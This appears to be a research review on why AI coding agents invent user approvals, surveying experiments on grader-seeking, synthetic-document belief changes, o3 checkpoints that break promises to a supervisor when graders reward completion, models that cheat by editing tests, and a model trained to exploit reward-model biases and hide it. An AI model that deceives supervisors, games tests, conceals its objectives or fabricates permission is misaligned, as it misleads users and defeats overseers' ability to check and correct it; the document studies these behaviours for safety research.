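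The low rate in internal use makes it less likely that thoughts about graders directly cause much of what agents do for real users, but it doesn't rule out an indirect effect. Training strengthens a behaviour along with whatever produced it, so a habit that began as an attempt to satisfy a grader can persist after the model has stopped thinking about the grader. The sessions also came from Anthropic's own use of the model and may not be typical. A real user's request can look like a test, particularly when an agent works alone on a bare machine from a long list of requirements.

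Anthropic doesn't consider the results a cause for concern about the model's alignment, but it thinks developers should monitor grader awareness because too much could affect how behaviour carries over from training to real use. It is more cautious about whether awareness also teaches a model to exploit the literal wording of tasks in general. It argues that its other safety tests should have revealed such a tendency, but those tests are less reliable if the model recognises them as tests. Anthropic describes a more direct experiment, which would steer the model towards grader awareness and check whether it cheats more, but it doesn't report a result. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what models believed their graders rewarded.

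## Experiments that change what a model believes is rewarded

A model that writes tidy code because it believes its grader rewards tidiness may produce the same code as a model that writes tidy code out of habit. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what both models believe the grader rewards and see which one changes its code.

Anthropic's steering experiments came close to this test, but they suppressed the idea of being graded altogether. In a July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed the grader would reward, without suppressing the idea of a grader.

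### The trouble with telling the model

The easiest way to change a model's belief about what is rewarded is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. The researchers did this by adding a note to short Python exercises that the grader rewarded one coding style and another party preferred the opposite. They swapped the two preferences in half of the cases. When they had instructed a model to favour one party above all others, the test reliably identified that party.

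Results for models without such instructions were unstable. With the note in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over the two other parties by 19 and 40 percentage points. When the prompt also included a one-line tag mentioning a "subtle bug", it instead favoured those parties over the grader, by 9 and 5 points. One GPT-5.5 transcript raised the possibility that the grader's stated preference was a trap. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so a model can be seeking reward even when it chooses the user.

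### Teaching a false belief with invented documents

The researchers therefore taught the belief through training, so that the test didn't need to mention a grader. They used synthetic document finetuning, which continues a model's training on invented documents written as though a false claim were true. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents for each claim, including news articles, academic papers and internal memos. In one, the script of a training video, an engineer tells colleagues that code written in a certain style passes OpenAI's quality checks 96% of the time, compared with about 81% for code in general. In another, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has ordered the whole company to use double quotation marks.

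The claims concerned three choices in Python that don't affect whether the code is correct:

- building a list in one compact expression (a list comprehension) or item by item in a loop
- using single or double quotation marks
- catching errors and carrying on, or letting the program fail at once

A model has little reason of its own to favor one style over another, so a change in style is fairly good evidence that it is following somebody's preference.

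The documents described what people and graders preferred, and the researchers tried to leave out descriptions of how AI models behaved. This avoided a problem with an earlier experiment, in 2025, when Anthropic trained models on documents about a fictional Claude that often cheated to earn reward, or on documents about one that never did. A model could imitate the Claude in those documents without caring about reward.

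Changing only the belief about the grader still wasn't enough. In an early trial, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that an EU regulation favoured list comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the regulation, and wrote list comprehensions. A model that wants to serve users could similarly infer that users like whatever the grader rewards.

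To block that inference, the researchers taught each model that the grader and one other party wanted opposite things. The other party was one of three:

- users, meaning the worldwide community of programmers who work with AI assistants
- OpenAI's leadership, representing the developer
- EU law, in the form of a fictional Digital Code Clarity Act

EU law served as a control, because a model writing a short program has little reason to think about it.

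### The grader gap

For each pair of parties and each style, the researchers trained two copies of the same model. The first copy learned that the grader preferred style f and the other party preferred the opposite. The second copy learned the reverse. Højmark and colleagues define the grader gap as

R(grader prefers f, other party prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, other party prefers f)

where R is the share of the copy's answers that use style f.

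In an invented example, the first copy learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer loops, and it writes comprehensions 80% of the time. The second copy learns the opposite and writes them 50% of the time, so the grader gap is 30 percentage points. If both copies wrote comprehensions 65% of the time, the gap would be zero, even if 65% was far above the original model's rate. A model that tended to write comprehensions regardless of who preferred them, or that gave both parties' preferences equal weight, would therefore show no gap. A negative gap would mean that the model followed the users' preferences over the grader's.

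A difference in percentage points can understate the effect when a model already uses one style nearly all the time. A rise from 95% to 99% is only four points, but it cuts the exceptions from one in twenty to one in a hundred. The researchers therefore took the logit of each rate before subtracting for their main comparisons. On that scale, the rise from 95% to 99% is 1.65, slightly more than the 1.39 for a rise from 50% to 80%.

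### The gap during o3's training

The main results come from four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are versions saved during a long run of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more capable. None had received safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, every style and both directions. They then gave each copy 14 kinds of coding task. Ten of these placed the code inside a dilemma, such as whether to disable a monitor, but for this comparison they scored only the coding style.

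Averaged over all the tasks, the gaps in the grader's favour over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law all grew between the first and last checkpoints. The researchers put the probability of a real increase at almost 100% in each case. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less. Those gaps should also have grown if training had simply made the model better at absorbing documents or more obedient to authority in general.

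The increase was clear on the short Python exercises, but the evidence was mixed on a set of longer exercises in which the model worked as an agent. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the model's preference for the grader over users probably shrank.

A more serious difficulty is that the later checkpoints recalled the invented documents more often while reasoning, and what they recalled was almost always the grader's preference. In one transcript, the last checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but didn't mention that the leadership wanted double ones. A model that doesn't think of the leadership's wishes hasn't knowingly overruled them. The checkpoints had learned those wishes, though, since each could usually name both parties' preferences when asked directly.

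The researchers tried to correct for this by counting only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly and misremembered none. The gap in the grader's favour still grew, but at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's answers on the ten added tasks met this condition. An answer could also count if its reasoning recalled only the grader's preference. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the model became more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted, but weaker evidence that it weighed the grader against the developer and chose the grader. Even so, a model fits the definition of reward-seeking quite well if it thinks of the grader without a reminder and adjusts its code to suit the grader.

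### When the grader rewards a broken promise

The researchers repeated the experiment using honesty instead of quotation marks, which few people care about. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

The model then faced a task it could finish only with a restricted file-editing tool. Using the tool required administrator rights from a supervisor, which the model could get only by promising never to use the tool. It could either admit that it was stuck or make the promise and break it.

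| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents as it did after learning from them that the grader rewarded completion, so it evidently didn't need the documents to teach it to lie. Learning the opposite nearly stopped the lying. The early checkpoint became more honest in both conditions, probably because all the documents discussed honesty and so made it more salient.

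In one transcript from the late checkpoint, the model had not forgotten the leadership's preferences. It recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest refusal, decided that the automatic tests would fail, and went ahead, noting "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

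The pattern also appeared in a second test, in which the model suffered bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had little effect on its behaviour at the early checkpoint and a large effect at the late one.

Of these experiments, the promise test comes closest to confabulated consent. The model needed a supervisor's permission to finish its task, and how it dealt with not having that permission depended on what it thought the grader would reward. But it got real permission, by making a promise that it then broke, rather than inventing it.

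### Testing the method on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance how much the behavior of a model like o3 depends on what it believes its grader rewards, so a large gap could reflect a flaw in the method. The researchers therefore tested the method on models whose training gave some indication of how strong this dependence should be.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had independently trained two of these models. One was a version of gpt-oss-120b and the other a version of Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. Redwood had used reinforcement learning to reward both for passing automatic tests on coding tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests.

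The average grader gap on the choice between list comprehensions and loops was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers also thought that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't explain why the cheating models' choices depended more on whether a grader preferred list comprehensions or loops. Training that rewards one kind of cheating seems to make a model more responsive to graders in general.

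The researchers built the other three models by training gpt-oss-120b to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. They instructed the model to act for one party and kept the runs in which it did so. They then rewrote its reasoning to remove the instruction, so that pleasing that party looked like the model's own goal, and trained the model on the edited runs.

On the short Python exercises, the method identified the right party for all three models. The model trained to please the grader, for example, favoured the grader over users by 81 points. But on the other three kinds of task, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users.

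The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and OpenAI had trained it to rank company policy above users' requests. The user-pleasing model had also learned its role less well than the others. When asked whom it served, it named users 82% of the time, whereas the grader-pleasing model named the grader 99% of the time and the leadership-pleasing model named the leadership 94% of the time. The user-pleasing model still favoured users more than the ordinary gpt-oss-120b did on all four kinds of task.

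This explanation is reasonable, but it limits what a grader gap can show about users' influence on a model. The gap compares that influence with the grader's, so a gap in the grader's favour is compatible with a considerable tendency to please users. Here, a model deliberately trained to please users still followed the grader on most kinds of task.

### Side effects and other limits

Training on thousands of invented documents may change more than one belief. The early checkpoint's general shift towards honesty looks like a side effect of this training. Comparing two copies removes only the side effects they share. The researchers point out that their documents contained no examples of AI behaviour to imitate, and that the method distinguished the cheating models from the ordinary ones. But they didn't compare the models on a broad range of unrelated tasks before and after the training.

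The documents about the grader might also have been more convincing than the rest. That would inflate the gap at any one checkpoint, but the gap's growth would need another explanation, such as later checkpoints finding the other documents less believable. The researchers asked the first and last checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were. The last checkpoint rated the documents about all four parties slightly lower, with no clear advantage for those about the grader. This is weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document may not reflect how much the model learns from it.

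Models could also notice that the claims were false and adjust their behavior. A search of about 80,000 answers found one in which the model wrote that the information about the grader might be a distraction. More capable models may notice more often, or notice without writing it down. If a future model showed no gap, it would be hard to tell whether it was indifferent to its grader or had not believed the documents.

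The rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, using checkpoints that OpenAI didn't release as products. Safety training might have reduced the gap. But the ordinary, publicly available gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points on list comprehensions, so the tendency isn't confined to unreleased models. Most of the tasks were also short, and an agent an hour into a project may behave differently from a model writing a ten-line function.

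The gap also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might value reward for its own sake or be trying to avoid retraining. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

### Siding with the grader against the user

In these experiments, a large grader gap means that a model does what the grader likes when users want the opposite. Such a gap fits poorly with the theory that models invent a user's permission because training made them seek the user's approval. It fits better with the theory that they invent permission because the grader rewards finished work. The weight o3 gave to users' wishes relative to those of OpenAI's leadership also barely changed during training, so there is no sign that this kind of reinforcement learning made users' wishes matter more.

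The experiments don't test either theory directly. The "users" in the documents were programmers as a group, with a shared taste in code. A coding agent that asks whether to commit is waiting for one person's decision, and it estimates what that person wants mostly from the conversation. A model could ignore a survey of programmers' preferences and still be influenced by an hour of Janus's replies. RLHF on people's judgments of conversations might also affect a model differently than the o3 run did.

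### A model built to please a flawed reward model

Before Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to measure a tendency that a model might already have, Anthropic had used such documents to create one. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), its researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model to practise finding hidden goals. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a replica built from the open model Llama 3.3 70B.

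They followed the same three stages as the original. First, they trained the model on documents describing 52 made-up biases in reward models. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to responses that include chocolate in recipes, recommend films, use unnecessary decimal places or remind people to vote.

They then had the model write several answers to each prompt, scored each answer by how many of the biases it exploited, and trained the model to favor the high-scoring answers. They trained directly on comparisons between answers, using Rafailov and colleagues' method, whereas the original study had used reinforcement learning at this stage.

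In the last stage, Claude tried to persuade the model to confess, and the researchers trained the model to prefer answers that revealed nothing. This fit the model's objective, because one of the invented biases was a strong dislike of answers admitting that RLHF has flaws.

The most informative result is that the model exploited five biases more often after the second stage, even though the researchers had left them out of that stage. The model had read that reward models favoured these biases, but no training had rewarded it for exploiting them. The simplest explanation is that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models liked, since separate habits for each rewarded bias wouldn't extend to the other five. The model didn't generalise in this way when the researchers instead trained it only to imitate high-scoring answers.

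This shows that a language model can behave in new ways because of what it believes about a reward model. But the researchers supplied that belief and then rewarded the model for acting on it, so the result doesn't show that ordinary RLHF produces a model that does this.

The objective was hard to find from outside. Before the last stage of training, persistent questioning often led the model to attribute its odd habits to biased reward models. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew about the biases. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which tests another way to get models to reveal what they know, also found that under ordinary questioning the rebuilt model never admitted to exploiting its reward. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an AI investigator that could question a model, analyse data and inspect the model's internal activity.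 The investigator solved Anthropic's auditing game only 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its early guesses. Combining the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42%.

The model's internal activity revealed more than its answers. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder and found one feature that was active when the model added a needless decimal place, recommended a film or urged people to vote. It was also active on the documents about reward models' biases, which suggests that the model had linked its habits to what it had read. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers don't know whether an investigator would have recognised its importance.

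Another auditing technique has the model write the user's next message, which makes it especially relevant to confabulated consent. The model had learned to keep its secret when speaking as the assistant, but it might reveal it when writing as the user. In Anthropic's original study, this technique revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of attempts, compared with 11.4% when the model was asked to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person.

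On the rebuilt model, both techniques worked before the concealment training but almost never worked afterwards. In the published example from before that training, the invented user complains about unnecessary decimal places and demands an explanation without any. In the example from afterwards, the invented user asks what the assistant's purpose is. The training targeted the assistant's answers but also changed what the model wrote as the user, which supports the idea that an assistant's training can affect the users it invents.

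The complaint about decimal places is also weak evidence against a simple link between pleasing a grader and inventing an approving user. This model had learned to please reward models, but the user it invented was suspicious and rather rude. This is only one example, though, and the conversation had opened with "What is your hidden goal?", which a friendly user is unlikely to ask.

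## Tests that could separate pattern completion from approval-seeking

A single invented message, such as a complaint about decimal places or one beginning "Yes, go ahead and commit!", is weak evidence about why the model wrote it. If the harness didn't insert the message, three explanations remain. The model may be completing a pattern it learned from ordinary text. Reward may have strengthened that pattern, so that the model writes "yes" more often out of habit. Or the model may be seeking approval, so that its reply depends on what it currently expects a user or grader to approve. To separate these explanations, we need tests for which they predict different results.

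| Observation | Pattern from ordinary text | Habit strengthened by reward | Approval-seeking | Has anyone made it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs show who produced the text | The model did | The model did | The model did | In one case |
| Share of invented replies that approve, against real users' replies at the same point | About equal | Higher, if approvals earned reward in training | Higher where approval pays or would please the user | No |
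| Base, instruction-tuned and reinforcement-trained versions of one model | Similar shares | Share rises with training that rewarded approvals | Share rises as the model learns what earns approval | No |
| Permission unlocks a rewarded action | No change, unless real users would also answer differently | More approvals, but only in situations like those in training | More approvals wherever the model can tell that permission pays | No |
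| Researchers change beliefs about the grader | No change | No change | Approvals follow the new belief, if the model seeks reward | Not for invented replies |
| Researchers change beliefs about the user | Replies follow what this user would type | Mostly the same, with a lean towards yes | Replies follow what this user would welcome | Not for invented replies |
| Internal activity marks the text as self-written | Possible | Possible | Possible | Not for invented replies |

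### Who wrote the words

Raw logs can't separate the three explanations, because the model writes the reply in all three, but they can show which cases need explaining. Cursor's staff sorted the messages in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* into ones the editor had added and ones the model had produced. Anthropic hasn't publicly done the same for the two commit messages.

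The useful record is the sequence of tokens the model generated, including any markers, and usually only the company running the model has it. A user's own log is a poor substitute, since most of the "user" entries that sg4tech examined came from software.

Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's notices saying that nobody has typed anything. Besides stopping Claude from acting on invented approvals, the line may change how often Claude writes them, which Anthropic could measure. A sharp fall in that rate would suggest that ambiguous notices had been prompting these approvals. If the rate stayed the same, Claude would be answering its own questions even when told that nobody had replied.

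### Why reported cases can't show an excess of approvals

Suppose models invent 1,000 user replies, 800 approving and 200 refusing. Suppose also that users report 5% of the approvals, because these lead to actions they didn't want, and 1% of the refusals. The public record would then contain 40 approvals and 2 refusals, so about 95% of the reported cases would be approvals. But if real users would also have approved 80% of the time, the models invented approval no more often than users would have given it.

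The ratio of approvals to refusals in the reports is the true ratio multiplied by how many times more likely people are to report an approval than a refusal. Here that is 4 × 5, or 20 to 1. Models that invented approvals and refusals equally often would produce the same 20 to 1 ratio if people were twenty times as likely to report an approval. Nobody has measured the reporting rates, so a collection of incidents, however large, can't show that models invent approvals more often than refusals.

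Researchers could avoid this problem by searching sessions that weren't selected for being unusual. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in a thousand contained an invented reply. A full search would then find about 20. If 16 of those expressed approval, the true share of approving replies could still be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. A search of this size would give a rough estimate of how often models invent replies, but only a vague idea of how often those replies express approval.

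The comparison also requires knowing how often real users approve, which depends heavily on what they are asked. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A model that invented approval 90% of the time would therefore approve single actions less often than real users do, and plans far more often. These figures come from dialogue boxes, and people may answer a typed "Shall I commit this?" differently.

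*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a better source of typed replies. It contains more than 229,000 prompts that developers wrote to coding agents, with full records of what the agents had just done. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns. Anyone could find the refusal rate for permission questions, which this figure doesn't measure, by extracting those questions from the data and counting the answers. The developers had all agreed to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical.

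Accurate prediction can also look like reckless approval. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If a model makes up a user's "yes" to a dangerous command late in a long session, it may be correctly predicting what a tired user would say.

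### Different versions of one model

No published study seems to have had the base, instruction-tuned and reinforcement-trained versions of a model write the user's answer to the same permission questions. In the nearest work on open models, *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) gave 11 models a question and an assistant's answer, then had each model write the user's next message.

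The models mostly didn't write anything a user would say. When the most likely token was always chosen, the Qwen3.5 models repeated the original prompt 78.5% of the time, and the gpt-oss models repeated the assistant's answer 70.2% of the time. Sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities gave better replies. On maths problems, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's share of genuine follow-ups from 0% to 22%.

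When Shekkizhar and colleagues added an open question such as "What do you think?" to the assistant's answer, gpt-oss-120b's rate of genuine follow-ups on one set of tasks rose from 1.3% to 25.7%. Most of the other models barely changed. This fits the two commit cases, in which Claude had just asked a question, and suggests that models differ in how strongly a question prompts them to supply the answer.

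Training on the assistant's side of conversations also changed what a small Qwen model wrote as the user. On the same tasks, its rate of genuine follow-ups rose from 1% to 48% after it learned from examples of collaborative conversations, and to 10% after reinforcement learning with a similar aim. A follow-up counted as genuine if it engaged with the answer, even when it included a complaint, such as "The poem is great, but I requested at least 350 words." The researchers didn't measure how often the replies approved.

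*AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, comes closer to replicating the invented messages themselves. It scanned 11,060 transcripts and found that some of its models continued past a closing question and wrote the user's reply. It traced this to an error in the data for KTO, a form of preference training that marks individual answers as good or bad. Some answers marked as good included a user's turn, so the models learned to write one.

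The evidence that a data error made the models invent users is unusually clear. Models that had learned only from examples didn't invent users, nor did the model the researchers had started from, and KTO models trained on corrected data stopped doing it. So preference training can lead a model to invent users without teaching it anything about who approves of what. In the published example, though, the invented user makes a request and gives no permission. Developers whose models invent users could check their own data for the same error before considering more complicated explanations.

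### Changing the payoff or the belief

Nobody has tested whether models invent permission more often when permission leads to reward. The simulated user in AuthorizationBench answered every time an agent contacted it, so there was never a missing answer for the agent to make up. The broken-promise test measured whether an agent would break its word to a supervisor, not whether it would invent permission.

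Højmark and colleagues could test confabulated consent with their method for changing a model's beliefs about the grader. They could teach one copy of a model that graders reward finished work and another that graders reward waiting for the user, then leave both copies' questions unanswered. If pattern completion causes the invented replies, both copies should produce the same ones. Researchers could also use Anthropic's steering method to suppress the idea of a grader and count the invented approvals.

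Changing a model's beliefs about its user does little to separate pattern completion from approval-seeking. If the model learns that its user is cautious, a good predictor and a model that wants to please the user will both write more refusals for the user. Researchers need a user whose answers differ from their later reactions. For example, they might describe someone who types "no" to every request to commit but rates a session more highly when the agent has committed anyway. A predictor should write "no" for this person, while a model seeking their approval has some reason to write "yes".

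### Whether a model recognises its own text

If a model's internal activity marked an invented "Yes" as its own writing, it would be harder to attribute the commit to confusion about who had spoken. No published study has tested this on invented consent, but a good deal of research has examined whether models recognise their own text in general.

Models do badly when researchers simply ask them to recognize their own writing. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Davidson, Surkov and colleagues asked ten models to pick out their own answers to questions, and the models tended to choose whichever answer seemed best. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten models had written a passage, and the results were close to chance. When asked whether they had written a passage themselves, most rarely said yes. However, *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability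 in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found that this small chat model could distinguish its own writing from a person's, while its base version barely could.

Models may also react to their own text without being able to report it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts. Its entropy was clearly lowest on its own answers, even when they appeared in the user's turn. The other four models were also most certain when reading their own text, so Llama's answers weren't simply easier to predict. The base version of Llama showed no such difference.

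They then followed OLMo 3 32B through its training. The effect was essentially absent in the base model. After the model had learned from example answers, the effect appeared only in the assistant's turn. Preference training extended it to text in the user's turn, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards widened the gap further. So a model that has been through all these stages might well react differently to a reply it invented than to one from a real user, even if both are labeled as the user's.

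G. and Lindsey see this as a shift from simulating a character towards acting as one, since recognizing its own text wouldn't help a pure predictor. They also offer a more mundane explanation. Training on the assistant's answers makes a model more confident, so its text contains few surprises, and even base models become more certain after unsurprising text. They tested complete answers to simple prompts, so it isn't known whether the effect holds for a six-word reply in the middle of an agent's work.

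A model's own account may not be reliable evidence about this reaction. When developers write the first words of a model's answer, the model can sometimes report that the words weren't its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models do this by comparing the text with what they had intended to say. G. and Lindsey found that in Llama this comparison uses a different mechanism from the change in entropy. So when Claude told Dwyer that he had written the order to deploy, its internal activity could still have matched its response to familiar text.

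No test of this kind can show that a model remembers writing something, because a language model's activity depends on the text in front of it. If a real user had typed the words Claude invented, in the same place and with the same markers, Claude's activity on reading them would have been essentially the same. The activity can indicate that a reply is the sort of thing the model would write, but a bare "Yes" provides almost no evidence of that. A more distinctive remark, such as "the decodeFloat discovery was key", would be a better test case.

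Researchers could more easily test how much the label on a text affects what a model does with it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took mistakes from models' reasoning and presented them again, word for word, as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. On maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the mistake when it appeared only in its own reasoning, but did so 60% of the time when a user's message repeated it. Some of the increase probably came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, because plain brackets or tags also helped one model tested. Researchers could study consent the same way, by putting "Yes, go ahead and commit!" in the agent's reasoning, in its reply and in a user's turn, then counting how often the agent commits in each case.

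### An experiment that could be run

The most useful experiment would add the missing human comparison and also change the payoff. It could start with 200 SWE-chat sessions in which the agent asked whether to commit its work and the user typed an answer. The researchers would cut each session just before the answer and keep the answers as a record of what real users said.

They would then write four versions of each session by combining two questions with two scoring rules. The agent asks either "Shall I commit this?" or "Shall I leave this uncommitted?", so permission to commit is a "yes" to the first question and a "no" to the second. A line in a settings file, which the user has no reason to care about, gives the rule for an automatic check. The run passes either only if there is a new commit at the end or only if the project's history is unchanged. "Yes" therefore helps the agent pass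 in two versions, and "no" helps in the other two.

Programmers would also answer both questions, some after seeing the scoring line and some without seeing it. If the line changed their answers, it would be affecting what a user would naturally say, and the researchers would need a different line.

OLMo 3 would suit this test because its developers have released a copy from each stage of training. The researchers would use plain labels such as "User:" for all the copies, since the base model hasn't learned chat markers. After the assistant's question, they would set the probability of the stop token to zero and sample 60 tokens at a temperature of 1. In some samples the assistant would keep talking, so they would also run a second set with the "User:" label already in place. The first set would show how readily the model starts writing as the user, and the second would show what it writes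 as the user.

With 50 samples for each version and each of four copies, the two sets would contain 320,000 short continuations, or about 19 million tokens. A language model could sort them into permission, refusal and neither, with people checking a sample. The results of Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that "neither" would be common, so the researchers should report it separately. The main measure is

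payoff effect = A(commit scores) − A(unchanged history scores)

where A is the share of clear answers that permit the commit. If a model permitted it 85% of the time when a commit scored and 60% when an unchanged history scored, the payoff effect would be 25 points. (These figures are invented.) If the effect varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 30 points, 200 sessions would fix its average to within about 4 points.

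If ordinary pattern completion explains the behavior, every copy should permit the commit about as often as people do, and the payoff should have almost no effect. A payoff effect that is absent in the base model and grows during reinforcement learning would be evidence of reward-seeking. This evidence would be especially convincing if the model switched to refusing when refusing was rewarded, because neither politeness nor a habit of saying yes would explain that change.

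Several results would not distinguish between the explanations. If the trained copies say "yes" to both questions more often than people do, whatever the scoring line says, the cause could be the Assistant's agreeable manner, a habit strengthened by reward, or an attempt to please the user. A payoff effect already present in the base model would also be ambiguous, because the base model might use the scoring line to predict how the story continues. A payoff effect of zero would not rule out reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues warn that models can treat claims in their prompts as unreliable, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with beliefs taught through invented documents.

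OLMo 3 may also never have been rewarded for continuing past its own questions. To account for this, the researchers could train two more copies on coding tasks with no user present to answer questions. The harness would let the agent finish only after a question and a reply, without checking who wrote the reply. One copy would be rewarded for committing its changes and the other for leaving the commit history unchanged. The researchers would have to suppress the stop token early in this training, because reward can strengthen invented replies only if the model produces some.

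The researchers would then reverse the scoring rule for both copies. If the copy rewarded for commits kept inventing permission even though commits were now scored as failures, it would have learned a habit. If it began to invent refusals, its replies would depend on which replies it predicted would score well.

### Whether the distinction is empty

One could argue that these experiments look for a difference that doesn't exist. Reinforcement learning turns a predictor of ordinary text into a predictor of text that scores well. If approving users appeared in the runs that scored well, this predictor will write an approving user. Saying that it "seeks approval" only describes the same prediction more dramatically. The mathematics of RLHF seems to support this argument, since the ideal result is the starting model's text conditioned on a high score.

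The objection is right about the tasks a model was trained on. A model that says "yes" from habit and one that says it because "yes" scores well will write the same replies for as long as "yes" keeps scoring well. If "yes" no longer scores well, or the model comes to believe that it doesn't, the approval-seeking model will stop saying it while the habitual one continues.

A defender of the objection could reply that a good enough predictor would stop too, because it would predict whatever scores well under the new rule. But its replies would then depend on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, which is all Højmark and colleagues mean by reward-seeking. Simulator theorists can still attribute the seeking to a character the network plays, and counting invented replies won't show whether they are right.

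The difference also affects what developers should do. If a model invents permission from habit, they can train the habit away in the situations where it occurs. Højmark and colleagues warn that when a model seeks reward, training against its misbehaviour may change only its beliefs about what is rewarded. Such a model might stop writing "Yes, go ahead" only where it expects someone to check who wrote it.
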